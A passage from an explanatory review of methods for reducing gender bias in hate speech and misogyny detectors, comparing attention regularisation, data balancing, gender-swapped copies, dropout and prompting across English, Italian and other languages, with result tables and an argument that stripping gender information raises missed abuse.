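In English, attention regularisation greatly improved the template results and slightly raised F1 on real tweets. The list-based method improved the template results almost as much but lowered F1 by ten points. When the team removed "woman" and "women" from the list, to imitate a developer who had overlooked a group, the list-based detector's F1 fell to 43.7.

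In Italian, F1 on real tweets also rose slightly. But every detector's AUC on the Italian templates was below 50, the score for random guessing. None could separate misogynous templates from harmless ones, so the small increase there isn't evidence of reduced bias.

The new version of BERT probably improves on ordinary BERT by raising fewer false alarms. The paper reports a 15% lower false-negative rate, which would usually mean less missed abuse, but it defines false positives as hateful posts that a detector takes for harmless ones, the reverse of the usual meaning. It also attributes about 95% of the difference between the detectors to harmless posts. In one example, ordinary BERT flagged a woman's post saying that she was a victim of rape and harassment, and the new version did not.

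Attanasio and colleagues also used low entropy to find the words that ordinary BERT relied on too heavily. The English list includes "girls", "stupid" and "trying" as well as slurs, and the Italian list includes "bella" (beautiful). Developers could use these lists to find gaps in their training data.

### Six remedies on the same comments

Each of these teams used its own data, which makes the remedies hard to rank. Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Fairness and Explainability*, compared several of them on English comments from Civil Comments. The gaps between comments about women and men are in percentage points:

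| Model and remedy | Accuracy | False-negative gap | False-positive gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, no remedy | 88.1% | 12.0 | 0.0 |
| Equal numbers of comments per group | 87.3% | 5.4 | 1.7 |
| Equal numbers per group and label | 87.0% | 7.3 | 1.0 |
| Gender-swapped copies | 86.7% | 7.6 | 2.0 |
| Dropout (randomly switching off parts of the model in training) | 88.2% | 3.5 | 1.5 |
| Attention regularisation | 87.7% | 7.1 | 0.1 |
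| Causal debiasing | 86.2% | 10.7 | 0.5 |
| Qwen3-4B, prompted, no remedy | 79.8% | 3.7 | 1.4 |
| Solved examples in the prompt | 80.7% | 9.2 | 2.5 |
| Instruction to imagine a fair world | 80.4% | 9.2 | 2.1 |
| Instruction to be fair | 79.8% | 5.2 | 0.4 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that no remedy works across all measures and kinds of bias. For gender alone, all six remedies tested with BERT narrowed the false-negative gap but slightly widened the false-positive gap. All three tested with the prompted model widened the false-negative gap. This agrees with work on pronoun resolution, where debiasing prompts gave inconsistent results.

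The gaps are absolute values, so again they don't show whether women or men were worse off. The team also left out comments with slurs, so the results provide little evidence about the most obvious abuse.

They then fine-tuned BERT with a penalty for relying on gendered words, similar to Jin and colleagues', and tried several ways of measuring that reliance. This substantially narrowed the false-negative gap, usually with little or no loss of accuracy. Their success may depend on having chosen the penalty strength that best balanced accuracy and fairness. Earlier researchers had considered only accuracy when choosing it, and found less benefit.

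### Why removing gender information can hurt

"Women belong in the kitchen" and "The plates belong in the kitchen" differ only in their subject, but only the first is hateful. A detector that can't distinguish between the subjects will either miss the first sentence or wrongly flag the second.

Completely removing gender information also causes errors when hate speech is more common in posts about one gender. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 posts about women are hateful, compared with 50 of 1,000 about men. A detector whose internal representation contains no information about gender must flag the same share of both groups. If it flags 75 of each, it misses at least 25 hateful posts about women and wrongly flags at least 25 harmless posts about men.

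Jin and colleagues tried training hate speech detectors so that a second classifier couldn't predict from their internal activity whether a post named a group. These detectors performed so poorly that the team left them out of its results. Elsafoury and Katsigiannis had a similar failure when they subtracted the gender direction after fine-tuning. In both of Sun's datasets, embeddings with weaker links between gendered and neutral words tended to produce detectors with fewer false alarms but more misses.

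Penalties on attention or on gendered words are less drastic, because the detector can still use the information when the rest of the sentence supports it. But a strong enough penalty would cause the same problem, so developers need to check whether the detector misses more abuse of women after they apply one, even if they only meant to reduce false alarms.

### Remedies tested in more than one language

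Most of these experiments used only English. Three remedies have results in at least one other language:

| Remedy | Study | Languages | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard debiasing of fastText | Şahinuç and colleagues | English, Turkish | Overall F1 slightly lower in English and slightly higher in Turkish |
| Attention regularisation | Attanasio and colleagues | English, Italian | F1 for misogyny slightly higher in both, bias clearly lower only in English |
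| Translated gender-swapped text | Vashishtha and colleagues | English and six Indian languages | Fewer stereotypes, no test of hate speech detection |

Fine-tuning on posts from the communities concerned has also improved detection in several languages, but in ALTO it often increased false alarms on harmless posts about women.

Only the translated text was designed for multilingual models, and its effect on detection is unknown. The nearest thing to a multilingual model debiased for misogyny detection is a 2020 Italian entry by Lees and colleagues at Jigsaw. They fine-tuned a multilingual BERT on the AMI tweets and added Wikipedia text, which they assumed to be harmless, to balance how often particular group names appeared in misogynous posts. Their detector had an F1 of 82.5 on real tweets. Attanasio and colleagues include it for comparison, but not the same model without the Wikipedia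 text, so the comparison can't show how much adding that text helped.
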